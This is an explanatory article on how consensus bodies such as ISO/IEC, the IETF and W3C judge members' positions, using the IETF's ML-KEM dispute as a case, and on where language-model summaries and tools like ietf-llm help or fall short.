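# Summarising members' positions in consensus standards bodies with language models: what social choice theory requires and where it falls short

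## What does consensus mean in a standards body, and who reports the positions?

Standards bodies write technical specifications for common use, such as the dimensions of a screw thread, the layout of a web page, or the steps by which two computers set up an encrypted connection. Compliance is mostly voluntary, so a standard that an important group of users refuses to adopt has largely failed. That is one reason the main international bodies seek consensus instead of deciding by simple majority.

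The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are national standards organisations. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's protocols, has no formal membership. Anyone may join a working group's mailing list and argue, so its only "members" are the individuals who take part. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web.

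Judging consensus, unlike counting votes, requires someone to read the comments or messages, work out each member's position and check whether the others have answered it. A position is what a member has said about a draft or an issue, including any reasons and conditions, such as "we can accept clause 7 if the test also covers low temperatures". Chairs and participants now hand some of this reading to language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text that can read and write prose. Standards bodies define the job differently, so whether a model does it well depends on the body's definition.

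### The definitions side by side

ISO and IEC merged their rulebooks in 2026. Rossi (2026) told ISO's committees, in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*, that the common edition would take effect on 5 October. That edition (ISO/IEC, 2026) keeps a definition of consensus from a 2004 guide. The IETF's standard is "rough consensus", which Resnick (2014) explained at length in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, published as RFC 7282 in the IETF's document series. W3C's latest Process Document (W3C, 2025) took effect in August 2025.

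| Body and stage | What has to hold | Who finds that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC, committee draft | General agreement, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from an important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take account of all views and reconcile conflicting arguments | The committee's chair, in consultation with its secretary |
| ISO and IEC, enquiry draft and final draft | At least two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | A count |
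| IETF working group | Real support, and every objection considered and answered, though not every objector satisfied | The working group's chair |
| W3C | Substantial support, and no sustained objection from anybody in the group | The group's chair, and a W3C Council if a Formal Objection remains |

Under the ISO/IEC rules, opposition counts as "sustained" only if a member has voiced it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the interests concerned maintains it, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests count as concerned. It records opposition that does not meet these conditions and carries on. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but does not have to succeed, and ISO/IEC state that such opposition is not a right of veto.

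*Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), an individual proposal and not IETF policy, finds that the IETF's standard for consensus and the ISO/IEC definition mostly coincide, with two exceptions. Since the IETF has no membership, it does not measure support against a defined body of concerned interests. And an IETF chair may go ahead over a well-founded objection that is still maintained, provided the alternatives are worse, whereas a body applying the ISO/IEC definition would have to find no consensus. The second exception holds if the definition is read alone, but the rules printed around it close much of the gap, since an ISO committee's leadership may also register an opposition it cannot resolve and continue the work. A clearer difference is that an objection in ISO needs the backing of an important part of an interest, while in the IETF one person with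 an unanswered technical point is enough.

Ballots follow different rules, in which sustained opposition plays no part. A national body votes yes, no or abstain. It may not make a yes conditional on changes, so a member with the position about clause 7 quoted above has to vote no or give up its condition. The count excludes abstentions and no votes without technical comments. Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, 22 for and 8 against. The draft passes the two-thirds test with 73 percent in favour but exceeds the one-quarter limit on negative votes, because 8 of 30 is 27 percent. If one of the eight gave no technical reasons, its vote is excluded, the negative share falls to 7 of 29, or 24 percent, and the draft passes. Because the result can depend on whether one comment is judged technical, ISO and IEC require the secretary to contact the national body within two weeks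 when this is unclear. A dispute that they cannot settle goes to the technical management board.

W3C has the strictest wording of the three, but it can overrule objections. Someone who cannot accept a decision may file a Formal Objection, which takes the matter to a higher level. W3C's guide to the procedure distinguishes *resolving* an objection, which means finding a solution that nobody objects to, from *deciding* it, which means ruling on whether it should stand. Councils upheld an objection to making the second edition of the Vibration API an "Obsolete Recommendation" and overruled one about references to an ISO/IEC standard in the Digital Credentials specification, according to W3C's index of cases.

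### Why the IETF answers objections and does not count them

RFC 2418, the IETF's 1998 working group guidelines, states that in general "the dominant view of the working group shall prevail". It adds that dominance is not determined by volume or persistence, that 51 percent of a group is not rough consensus, and that 99 percent is better than rough. The wording has caused trouble ever since, and a reader could easily mistake the process for a supermajority vote with no set threshold.

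Resnick rejected that reading. He argued that a chair may declare rough consensus once the group has truly considered an objection and made an informed decision that it is answered or is not serious enough to stop the work. Numbers only help to start the conversation. This is why people in IETF meetings hum for or against an option while the chair listens for where support lies. Resnick gave two reasons for not deciding by numbers. A body without a membership roll cannot say who has a vote, and anyone can recruit supporters. The second reason is that a flaw in a protocol remains a flaw however many people like the design.

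Resnick argues from two cases. In the first, more than a hundred active participants broadly agree on a protocol, but a few object that it will congest the network because it has no mechanism for backing off when traffic builds up. Nobody on the list replies. The chair issues a last call, and a hundred people write that the document is ready. Resnick holds that the group still lacks even rough consensus, because nobody answered the objection. The group was free to dismiss the objection after considering it.

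In the second case, which reverses the numbers, half a dozen experts do all the work in a small group. One wants to replace a well-known algorithm with a more elegant one that runs especially well on that member's hardware. The others reply that the existing algorithm is widely deployed, works acceptably even on that hardware, and carries less risk, and the chair finds rough consensus to keep it. The objector then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to post in favour of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for information that the group has not weighed, and none replies. The chair may still declare rough consensus to keep the existing algorithm, with five people for it and a hundred against.

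Relying on a chair's reading of the discussion instead of a count is a good defence against packed ballots, but the result is harder to check, because a member who distrusts it has to go back through the whole discussion rather than recount. Resnick calls the second case degenerate and probably the hardest call a chair can face, and expects that an appeals body would find it very difficult to sort out. Participants contested this kind of reading in the IETF's dispute over ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers.

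The IETF also has not settled which text it wants. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), the planned replacement for RFC 2418, drops the remark about percentages but keeps the "dominant view" and the statement that a show of hands or a hum can determine consensus. It also keeps a rule of thumb for checking a meeting's decision on the mailing list. If a hundred people were in the room and only a few on the list disagree, the chair should treat the decision as confirmed. This rule is hard to reconcile with the congestion case. Nottingham and Resnick would drop the dominant view, the percentages and the idea that a hum can determine anything. Both texts were still drafts as of August 2026, and a summary that satisfied one could fall short of the other.

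### The path of a comment

A national body that finds a problem in an ISO committee draft, such as a test method that gives unreliable readings in the cold, normally has eight weeks to send a comment. No more than four weeks after the deadline, the secretariat, the office that runs the committee, compiles all the comments in a table and circulates it to the members. In consultation with the chair and the project leader, the secretariat also proposes whether to discuss the comments at a meeting, circulate a revised draft, or go on to the ballot. If it proposes a revised draft or a ballot, the table must also show what it has done about each comment. The committee has to respond to every comment, and two participating members can force a meeting if they disagree with a proposal to skip it.

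Only views expressed in a minuted meeting can count as sustained opposition, so a national body that remains dissatisfied benefits from repeating its point in one. Whoever writes the minutes therefore affects what opposition the chair can later find. At the enquiry stage, all national bodies have twelve weeks to vote, and the secretariat then has another twelve to produce a full report. The report contains the result, the chair's decision, and the text of each comment alongside the secretariat's observations, so members can check the observations against the original words. Technical changes are no longer possible at the final draft stage, and a technical comment submitted then is recorded as "noted for future consideration".

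In an IETF working group, the complaint would arrive as a message to a public, archived mailing list, and the document's editor would probably deal with it. Nottingham and Resnick treat feedback as an objection only once someone has raised it against a decision and maintained it after the group's reply. The group can then change the text to address the objection, or the objector can withdraw it or decline to press it. If neither happens, the chair may find that the objection does not bear on the merits, or that it identifies a real problem but the alternatives' weaknesses outweigh it. The chair has to give reasons for either finding after a full discussion. An objection that is not resolved in any of these ways blocks consensus.

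The second of those outcomes is hard to identify. Under the 2026 proposal, an objector retracts a point by declining to press it, but not merely by failing to repeat it. Resnick's 2014 document was stricter, because it held that a real technical problem stays open even if the person who raised it gives up or disappears. Anyone summarising the thread has to distinguish a member who was persuaded from one who was worn out, even though the archive may contain no further messages from either.

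The chair writes, or is responsible for, most of the summaries. Salz and colleagues make the chair responsible for the minutes of each session and require a report of about a paragraph to the area director, who oversees a set of related working groups. On the mailing list, the chair usually states what he or she takes the consensus to be and invites corrections. When the group considers a document finished, the chair sends it to the area director. A document shepherd, often one of the chairs, writes an accompanying account of how broad the agreement was and where the controversy lay. The document then goes to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the area directors and the IETF's chair, which approves standards. The IESG also judges whether the IETF as a whole agrees. A working group confirmed this understanding in July 2026, according to minutes from the IETF (2026).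 Area directors who did not follow the list will know the objections largely from the shepherd's and the chair's accounts, unless they go back to the archive.

W3C's staff, known as the Team, report on a Formal Objection before a Council rules on it. W3C's template for Council reports requires a rationale, which should address each argument in the objection. The Team's report can strongly influence the ruling. When someone objected to the Vision for W3C, a proposed statement of the consortium's aims, all the potential Council members agreed to adopt the Team's recommendation through a shortcut in the rules.

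### Reporting, combining and declaring

These documents can all be called summaries, but they serve different purposes. Suppose a thread discusses three designs, A, B and C. A summary might include the sentence "Four members object to A because it has no fallback; two of them would accept it with one, and nobody has replied to the other two," which *reports* positions. "The group prefers B to A" *combines* positions into a single view and attributes it to the whole group. "There is rough consensus for B" *declares* a result, after which the work moves on.

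Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective choice. It usually starts from a preference profile, the list of all members' rankings of the options. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns the profile into one ranking or one choice. Suppose nine members rank three designs: four put A first, then B, then C; three prefer B, then C, then A; two prefer C, then B, then A. If the design with the most first places wins, the group chooses A. If the group compares the designs in pairs, B wins, beating A by five to four and C by seven to two. Because the same rankings can produce different winners, "the group prefers" means little until somebody names the rule. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can satisfy every condition on a short list of modest ones. On a mailing list, people rarely post rankings, so whoever combines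 the messages must first construct the profile from prose.

ISO/IEC place the responsibility for judging consensus entirely on the committee's leadership. Nottingham and Resnick would reserve it to the chair, and would have other participants avoid even characterising the consensus until the chair has established it. A language model asked only to summarise the thread can easily overstep. Suppose it writes, "There is broad support for B, with minor concerns about complexity." By reporting "broad support", it combines the positions using a rule that nobody chose, and by calling the concerns "minor", it judges the merits of an objection, which is the chair's job. It also leaves out who raised the concerns and whether anyone answered them, and in the IETF the chair cannot declare rough consensus without knowing whether they were answered.

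## How do consensus procedures misreport what members hold?

From April 2025 to the summer of 2026, the IETF's TLS working group argued over whether to publish a nine-page document. The chairs, an area director and several participants gave conflicting accounts of who supported it and what the others objected to. The mailing list is public, so anyone can compare those accounts with what people wrote.

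TLS (Transport Layer Security) encrypts most web traffic. Two computers begin a connection by agreeing on a secret key, and until recently nearly all of them used methods, such as elliptic-curve cryptography, that a large quantum computer could break. In August 2024 the US standards institute NIST published ML-KEM, a method meant to withstand quantum computers. Most web connections that use ML-KEM today combine it with an elliptic-curve method in a "hybrid", so an attacker has to break both. Deirdre Connolly's draft specifies ML-KEM on its own. Supporters want a stable reference for the customers and governments that ask for the standalone version. Opponents think ML-KEM is too new to trust by itself and see almost no downside to keeping the second layer.

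### Four counts of one adoption call

On 1 April 2025 the group's chairs, Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, asked whether to adopt the draft. Adopting a draft makes it the group's document to revise but does not commit the group to publishing it. Two weeks later they closed the call, writing in the thread *WG Adoption Call for ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*: "It looks like we have consensus to adopt this draft". Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and the draft's most persistent opponent, complained the same day.

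Paul Wouters, the area director responsible for the group, replied before the chairs did. He saw "clearly consensus" in 67 responses, with the "vast majority" in favour and "a few dissenting opinions". Thomas Bellebaum, a participant, then counted 22 people for adoption and 7 against in the adoption-call thread.

Official figures were not published until six and a half months after the adoption call had closed. Bernstein complained to the area directors in June and appealed to the IESG in August. The IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) denied that appeal on 1 October because his complaint disclaimed rights that every contributor grants to the IETF. The IESG did not rule on the adoption and told him to file again. He refiled the complaint and appealed a second time. The IESG (2025) answered on 31 October, and the next day Wouters published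 the figures in an evaluation of the call that the IESG had requested.

| Who counted | For | Against | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wouters, April 2025 | "Vast majority" of 67 responses | "A few" | Not stated |
| Bellebaum | 22 | 7 | None |
| Wouters, November 2025 | 23 | 6 | 1 |
| Bernstein | 20, and 2 more with conditions | 7 | None |

The figure of 67 cannot be a number of people, because Wouters reported in November that there were about 40 messages during the call and 50 afterwards, from 30 participants. The other three counts differ over only a few people, and readers could identify them because Wouters listed everybody by name in November. He counted Connolly, the draft's author, as a supporter, although by Bernstein's account her three messages during the call commented on particular points and took no side. He listed Bellebaum as "prefer not, but okay if we do", but Bellebaum had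 written that he agreed with another opponent and "would not support adoption of non-hybrids". Bellebaum objected to the entry, and Wouters thanked him for the clarification.

These corrections hardly change the proportions. Support was 77 percent on Wouters's November figures and 76 percent on Bellebaum's. But the evaluation recorded Bellebaum, an opponent, as someone who could live with the decision, which is a serious mistake in a body where one unanswered technical objection can matter more than twenty expressions of support. It also included Bernstein's two conditional supporters in the total of 23 without indicating that their support had conditions.

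Wouters also summarised the arguments. Most supporters had not explained their position, which he called typical. He took their main concern to be organisations that rely on NIST's standards and certification for their security requirements, and said some thought a single method simpler. Opponents, he wrote, held that having a failsafe is better than having none whichever algorithm is used, that hybrids add almost no overhead, and that publication as an RFC would signal too much approval of something the IETF does not recommend. In his own assessment, he knew of no basic flaw in ML-KEM and found it odd to urge a rapid move to post-quantum methods while fearing that they might be broken. He noted strong agreement that the registry of TLS options should not mark standalone ML-KEM as recommended. He concluded that the case against publication rested more on "personal opinions of risk and trust"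 than on facts that all participants shared.

Bernstein's main complaint was that the objections remained unanswered. His own objection cited SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that researchers broke, and a count showing that 48 percent of the 69 first-round entries in NIST's competition had been broken. Wouters kept the conclusion about a failsafe but dropped this evidence. Bernstein had also replied on the list to the argument that the opponents' fears were inconsistent. He wrote that deploying ML-KEM limits the damage if somebody builds a quantum computer, and keeping the elliptic curve limits the damage if ML-KEM fails, so a careful engineer can want both. By his account, nobody responded, and Wouters repeated the original argument without mentioning the reply.

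Bernstein (2026) lists further objections from the adoption period in *Complaint to IAB regarding a declaration of consensus*. Wouters's evaluation does not mention one of them, which was that the draft violates the working group's charter.

Some of Bernstein's criticism goes too far. He treated the phrase "rough consensus" in the November evaluation as a quiet retreat from the chairs' earlier claim of "consensus", but he had already been told in the adoption-call thread that adoption was based on rough consensus. He also faulted Wouters for judging the merits at all, but a chair cannot find rough consensus without judging them to some extent. The stronger criticism is that Wouters often reported whether an argument persuaded *him*. The evaluation contains no quotations from the thread or links to it, so a reader would have had to search the archive to learn whether the group had considered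 an argument and who had replied to whom.

### Three last calls and a fraction

In a working group last call, the chairs ask whether a document is ready to leave the group. The TLS group held three for this draft. The first ended on 26 November 2025, and Salowey (2025) reported in *WG Last Call* that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is". He wrote that the largest number wanted to publish it unchanged, a significant number wanted changes first, and a "small, but vocal" number did not want it published at all. The chairs asked Connolly to add text on the reasons to prefer a hybrid and promised another last call to check for rough consensus.

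Salowey's message separates people who want changes from people who reject the document, which is useful because the two groups need different responses from the author. But it gives no figures or names, and it calls the opponents "vocal" without saying what they argued. Within three months, it was also being misreported. During the second last call, Wouters told the list that the draft had passed the first one, provided that the author added clarifying text, and that the new call concerned only that text. Salowey's message supports neither claim, but one participant then asked the chairs to disregard anybody who reopened the wider question.

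The second last call ran from 12 to 27 February 2026. Bernstein read the messages and counted 22 people against publication and 21 for it, listing names and quotations. An opponent's campaign message, in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, later presented this count as a vote that had gone "22-21 against publication". The result is so close that it depends on how conditional positions are counted. John Mattsson supported publication if and only if all the text on reusing keys was removed, and Bernstein counted him against. Peter Campbell supported it provided that the group's formal-analysis reviewers had looked at it, and Bernstein counted him in favour. Both choices are defensible, since Mattsson also wrote that the current version should not be published. But counting Mattsson in favour, with no other change, would make the result 22-21 for publication.

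Neither version of the score amounts to consensus, and the chairs did not claim consensus. On 23 March they posted three points for the author to address: key reuse, text preferring hybrids, and whether to explain the motivation for the draft. Rewording the draft on these points could change the position of people like Mattsson. By Bernstein's reading, though, about 20 of the 22 opponents objected to publishing any standalone specification, so no edit to the draft would satisfy them. The chairs may have meant the list only as tasks for the author, but as a summary of members' positions it left out the most common objection.

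Salowey (2026), in *WG Last Call*, opened the third call on 24 June with a much clearer question, whether the group should publish a document specifying standalone ML-KEM at all. Without rough consensus, the group would stop work on it. The chairs explained that they were asking again because the group had since agreed to mark a hybrid as recommended and to prohibit the reuse of key shares across connections, which dealt with one of the earlier objections. Three other standards organisations, including the mobile-network body 3GPP, had also sent statements that the chairs read as support for publication. The chairs asked participants to "refrain from further discussion", since most of the arguments had come up several times.

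That request is central to the disagreement about procedure. Bernstein (2026), in *WG Last Call*, replied that the IETF's rules require open review and discussion to resolve disagreements and give chairs no power to end discussion early. He pointed out that supporters contradicted one another about who would use the specification. Some expected almost nobody outside the US National Security Agency (NSA) to need it, while others reported that they had already built it into the Chrome browser. On the other side, Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, described publication as providing a stable specification of *how* to use standalone ML-KEM for those who choose it. This description addresses the fear that the IETF is recommending the method, but not Bernstein's prediction that buyers will take any RFC for an endorsement.

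By then both camps were appealing to people outside the group. One campaign message directed readers to instructions for taking part and complained that the chairs were holding Bernstein's posts for approval for up to two business days. Gutmann (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, wrote that both sides had tried to stack the vote.

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to go ahead. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, reports that more respondents had supported publication than opposed it, and that Salowey acknowledged that raw counts do not establish rough consensus. The chairs therefore also estimated support among people who already took part in the group and others with demonstrated expertise, and put it at "roughly 7/10".

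Chairs have good reason to discount recruits, but the chair in Resnick's example of the hundred recruits first asks each of them for information that the group has not yet weighed. The TLS chairs had asked everybody to state a position and not to argue, so they had less evidence for distinguishing a newcomer with a point from one who had merely answered an appeal, and they had to sort people by standing.

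Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads work on post-quantum cryptography at the European Commission and had opposed the draft herself, asked the chairs for the numbers and the method of weighing. Salowey replied that the mail was public, that no threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis". He was right that there is no threshold, but for that reason the fraction cannot justify the decision. A reader needs to know whether the group had answered Nadim Kobeissi's objection about the security of combined methods, and whether Tanja Lange was right when she wrote on 6 July that nobody had addressed any of her concerns. A reader cannot learn either from "Roughly 7/10", and nobody can check the fraction without a list of who belonged to the subset. Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible answer, but argues that once the chairs had introduced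 a number, they owed an account of how they produced it.

The last round did change some positions and some text. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had pressed for a formal analysis in earlier rounds, wrote that the new draft resolved his technical objections, but gave no opinion on publication. After the call, the chairs added a passage responding to Jacob Appelbaum's warning that ML-KEM can expose the raw output of a computer's random number generator to the other party. A summary that gave only the final split would omit both changes.

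### What the appeal decided, and where the draft stands

Bernstein took the 2025 adoption decision to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which hears appeals against the IESG. The IAB (2026) lists his appeal under 24 April 2026 and its response under 30 June. It denied the appeal, but said in its response that Wouters's first description of the call "did not accurately describe the record". It acknowledged that he later gave a better description.

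Opponents repeated that phrase during the third last call, and the IAB issued a clarification, which *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) quotes at length. The IAB had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion in declaring rough consensus, or that consensus was absent. It described its remark as a narrow one about the accuracy of one account, not anybody's intent, and as encouragement to chairs and area directors to take care when they summarise what participants wrote. Andrew Lee, who had used the phrase against Wouters, replied that he had quoted it word for word. His quotation was accurate, but Wouters still had grounds to complain, because a reader who saw only those words would not learn that the IAB had denied the appeal.

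In its decision, the IAB accepted that the chairs could reasonably find rough consensus for adoption and that the first official description of the evidence was wrong. An inaccurate report does not by itself overturn a result, but it remains inaccurate even when the result is correct.

The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August on the draft *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026). By early November the draft had passed the IESG and was waiting for the RFC Editor, who prepares documents for publication. The draft is classed as informational, which places it outside the standards track, and it marks its three options "N" in the "Recommended" column of the registry. Under the definition that the draft reproduces, N means that the IETF has made no statement about whether a mechanism is suitable. It does not necessarily mean that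 the mechanism is flawed. The published RFC will nevertheless carry the IETF's standard statement of consensus, because the IETF found rough consensus to publish a description of standalone ML-KEM. It found no rough consensus to recommend using it, a difference that "the IETF reached consensus on standalone ML-KEM" would hide.

### Errors that a better summary would avoid

Several failures in this dispute arose when the reports were written, and the archive already contained the information needed to correct them.

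The simplest error was to treat the number of messages as a measure of support. Wouters's 67 responses were presumably emails, and a thread grows fastest when people disagree. In the second last call, hundreds of messages mentioned the draft in their subject line, but fewer than fifty people took a clear side. A summariser who counts messages gives the most weight to whoever posts most, and the measure gets worse as language models make messages easier to write. The remedy is to count each person once and keep the count separate from the arguments.

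Merging and relabelling objections does more harm, because the result still looks like a fair summary. This happened to the opposition between February and March 2026. Some participants thought the whole idea unsafe, others wanted the reasons for it spelled out, and Mattsson wanted certain text removed. In their three points, the chairs turned all of these objections into requests for edits. On a smaller scale, Kobeissi asked the chairs during the same call to treat his message as a blocking objection and to reflect it accurately in any summary. Another participant answered as if he had demanded a veto, saying that rough consensus is "not veto-based". Kobeissi agreed, and wrote that he had never claimed otherwise.

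This kind of relabelling is hard to detect from the summary alone because each new label is a plausible paraphrase. "Wants text preferring hybrids" and "wants only hybrids" differ by a few words but call for opposite decisions. Quoting each objector and linking to the message would let objectors spot the change at once, as Bellebaum did when he found his name on Wouters's list.

Silence is a harder case because the fault lies partly in the summary and partly in the rules. When Bernstein first challenged the adoption decision, someone, evidently Wouters, replied in the adoption-call thread that being the only one to question the consensus should make him doubt his own reasoning. Six other people had opposed adoption. They may have accepted the outcome, thought a challenge pointless, or not yet read the chairs' message. Reporting their silence as agreement was an error in the account, and "nobody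 else has commented on the declaration" would have been accurate. But many procedures also attach a consequence to silence, as the IETF's rule of thumb for confirming a meeting's decision on the mailing list does. A summariser cannot change such rules, but it can avoid writing "agreed" where the evidence supports only "did not object".

### Failures that lie in the procedure

A summary can also reproduce every message accurately and still misrepresent the positions members hold, because the procedure influenced what they wrote or kept some of them from writing.

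Fatigue from long disputes can affect the positions members state. Rich Salz is among the opponents of adoption in Wouters's 2025 list. In the second last call he first supported publication because some communities want the standalone version, even if the group does not think it best. He then withdrew his support and wrote that he objected neither to publishing the draft nor to leaving it unpublished, because "Life's too short". Anyone comparing the lists would see one fewer opponent and might infer that the arguments had persuaded him. Fatigue affected supporters too. Filippo Valsorda backed publication on technical merit and also to end the drain on the group's time, and Nico Williams backed it partly because "the ship has sailed". These positions on publication were real, but they only partly reflected views on the design.

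Repeated calls also make it unclear whether an old objection still counts. In a parallel dispute over ML-DSA, a post-quantum method for digital signatures, Bernstein named 14 people who had gone on record against a standalone version before the last call ended. He had sent a new objection because he did not trust the chairs to keep counting his earlier one, and he says they kept the new one off the list. The chairs found consensus. If members have to restate an objection at every stage, the final record will favour those with the most time, and a summary of only the latest thread will add to that bias. A summariser can reduce the bias its summary adds by including earlier objections with their dates.

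Deciding matters in batches produces a different error, because members give formal answers on matters they never discussed. The best-known example is Office Open XML, the Microsoft Office file format, which the industry body Ecma submitted to ISO and IEC for fast-track approval. The draft failed the ballot that closed in September 2007. Only 53 percent of participating members voted in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26 percent of all votes were negative, just over the limit of a quarter. National bodies sent about 3,500 comments, many of them duplicates, and Ecma proposed 1,027 responses.

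Delegates had five days in Geneva in February 2008 to go through those responses. They discussed roughly a fifth of the proposed changes and settled most of the rest in a written ballot, where each delegation could approve, disapprove or abstain. National bodies then had a month to reconsider their original votes. This time 75 percent of participating members voted in favour and 14 percent of all votes were negative, so the draft passed. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

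An accurate report of the Geneva meeting would have recorded that the delegates approved hundreds of changes, but it would have shown almost nothing about what most delegations thought of any one of them, because the meeting had to get through a thousand items in five days. A summariser could at most have marked which items the delegates debated and which they decided without the full meeting considering them, so that nobody later cited the undebated items as considered agreements.

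The remaining failure concerns people who don't take part in the process. In the TLS dispute, the chairs could point to letters from other standards organisations as evidence of demand. The people whose traffic TLS protects have no comparable channel unless they join the mailing list themselves. When more opponents appeared in the spring of 2026, Wouters called them "drummed up" and without "skin in the game", and Bernstein replied that billions of people depend on TLS. Both had a point, since some of the newcomers had probably come because someone appealed to them, and a person can have a great deal at stake in a protocol without following its working group.

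The absence of some groups from drafting matters more where standards support legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so those who draft the standard help decide what compliance means in practice. Even a careful summary of a drafting committee's comments will not include the positions of absent groups, and a language model asked to supply them would have to invent them. A summary can state which kinds of interest groups took part and which did not, but only the standards body can bring in the missing ones.

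## What are language models already doing in standards work?

The TLS dispute ran to hundreds of messages, and few people who want to know what happened will read them all. Mark Nottingham, who co-wrote the 2026 proposal on IETF decision-making, maintains *ietf-llm*, a program that lets a language model search an archive of such messages. Its documentation includes a sample question about how the debate on ML-KEM evolved in the TLS group. Other participants use models to turn recordings into minutes, to compare companies' submissions, and to write messages that end up in the archive. A model that summarises a record may therefore be given text that another model has condensed or reworded.

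### Searching a working group's archive

The program, which is not itself a language model, downloads a working group's public record (charter, drafts, minutes, slides, transcripts, mailing list, and issues on the code-hosting site GitHub) and makes it searchable for whatever model the user prefers. It first uses ordinary code to write short index files. One lists every mailing-list thread with its subject, participants, dates and number of messages, and another lists the participants with their roles and message counts. If the user switches on semantic search, the program also splits the record into passages, one per email or issue comment, and a small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The user's model can then read the index files, search for the passages closest in meaning to a question, and fetch the full messages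 in date order.

According to its project page, *ietf-llm* can summarise "every distinct position on a topic, who holds it", and how the chairs ruled. Whether the user gets such a summary depends on settings that are easy to overlook. By default the program gathers twelve months of mailing-list history, so someone who first downloaded the TLS record in July 2026 would have missed the adoption call of April 2025 and the objections made in it. The function that lays out a debate in date order leaves out replies unless the model requests them. Some replies will match the search anyway, but the model can't distinguish a reply it never fetched from one that was never written, and in the IETF the question is often whether anybody answered an objection. Objections that use unusual vocabulary may also fall outside the closest matches.

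Nottingham wrote a companion package, ietf-skill, to address a different weakness. He presented both tools in *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* at the IETF's meeting in Vienna in July 2026. The package consists of plain-text instructions that a model loads before it starts work. One set of instructions covers how to interpret what a group has decided. Agreement among the people who talk most is a signal, but nothing is decided until a chair declares consensus. Consensus is not a vote count, so a poll during a meeting only indicates opinion in the room. A declared consensus can be reopened, nothing is final until Last Call, and agreement in a working group is not agreement in the IETF. The model should not attribute an individual's position to a company or infer an employer from an email address. It should also check what kind of document it is reading, because an unadopted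 draft has no standing in the IETF and not every RFC is a consensus standard.

These norms address how a model tends to overstep when it is simply asked for a summary. They help less with the evidence behind a decision. A model that followed them perfectly would report the correct outcome of the TLS adoption call but could still repeat the area director's misleading figure of 67 responses. Nottingham calls the instructions "just my opinions" and gives no results on how well models follow them.

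### What the 3GPP study measured

The most direct attempt to test models on members' submissions is *Using generative AI to support standardization work*, which Staron, Ström and colleagues published in August 2024, working with the telecoms company Ericsson. It examines 3GPP, the mobile-network standards body, where companies submit documents of five to thirty pages before a meeting. The topic's leader then has to sort out which points everybody accepts, which ones some companies reject, and which ones a company would accept if, say, the bandwidth changed.

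Their system summarised each section of each document with BART, a small language model by present standards. A second small model, MiniLM, turned the sections into lists of numbers, which the system used to score how similar each pair of sections was, giving the heading and the content equal weight. The researchers tried it on a single meeting from May 2021 about cheaper devices that use less bandwidth. Two people judged the output, a domain expert who had not taken part in the meeting and the delegate who had led it.

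An expert delegate rated ten summaries from 1 to 5, and the ratings for content averaged 2.7. One summary left out the three options that were the document's main contribution. Another was accurate but missed the main point, that going from 100 MHz to 20 MHz saves power. The delegate thought most summaries captured the basics but at the wrong level of detail, and wanted them to list the companies' actual proposals.

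The similarity scores look much better. When the researchers compared sections, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with both judges' scores. But correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, even if one set is consistently lower. The model gave the five most similar pairs about 0.91, while the delegate gave them between 0.35 and 0.45 and gave all five of the least similar pairs zero. Because the sample had five pairs from each extreme and none from the middle, almost any sensible measure would correlate strongly, and Staron and colleagues advise caution about the figure. For whole documents, the correlation was 0.66 with the delegate, who left three of the ten pairs unscored, and 0.49 with the expert. The abstract gives the range as 0.66 to 0.98, which omits the expert's result for whole documents.

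A more basic problem is that two documents can be similar because they discuss the same thing, even when they disagree about it. Better models do not fix this if the measure stays the same. In the paper's own example, one company accepts 20 MHz and another does not, but the wording barely differs. Yet the judges' comments on the pairs are about which topics each document covers and in how much detail, and none mentions one company accepting what another rejects. The study therefore provides some evidence about finding documents on the same subject, but very little about finding agreement. Current models are far more capable than BART, and controlled tests of newer models are a better guide to how faithfully they report positions.

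### Minutes from a transcript

Volunteers take the minutes of IETF working group sessions. Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 specification, describes chairs begging for a minute-taker at the start of each meeting, and says many people he knows find the minutes so unreliable that they go back to the video. At a Zurich meeting of AIPREF, the working group on AI preferences, he and others proposed abolishing minutes and making the automatic transcripts the record. Most people disliked the idea. In October 2025, Rescorla, Thomson and colleagues (2025) suggested a milder version in *Automatic Minutes Generation*, in which chairs would receive each transcript as candidate minutes to approve, correct or annotate.

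Raw transcripts are hard to read, so Rescorla also built a program that generates minutes, which he describes in Educated Guesswork's *I automatically generated minutes for five years of IETF meetings*. The program finds each session's recording, downloads the transcript and sends it to a model with a fixed prompt. In the prompt, he asks for key discussion points, decisions and action items, and next steps. He also specifies that people participate as individuals, not as company representatives, and that IETF meetings do not judge consensus, although the minutes may mention a poll of the room. He began with one of Anthropic's Claude models and switched to Google's Gemini Flash because it was faster and cheaper.

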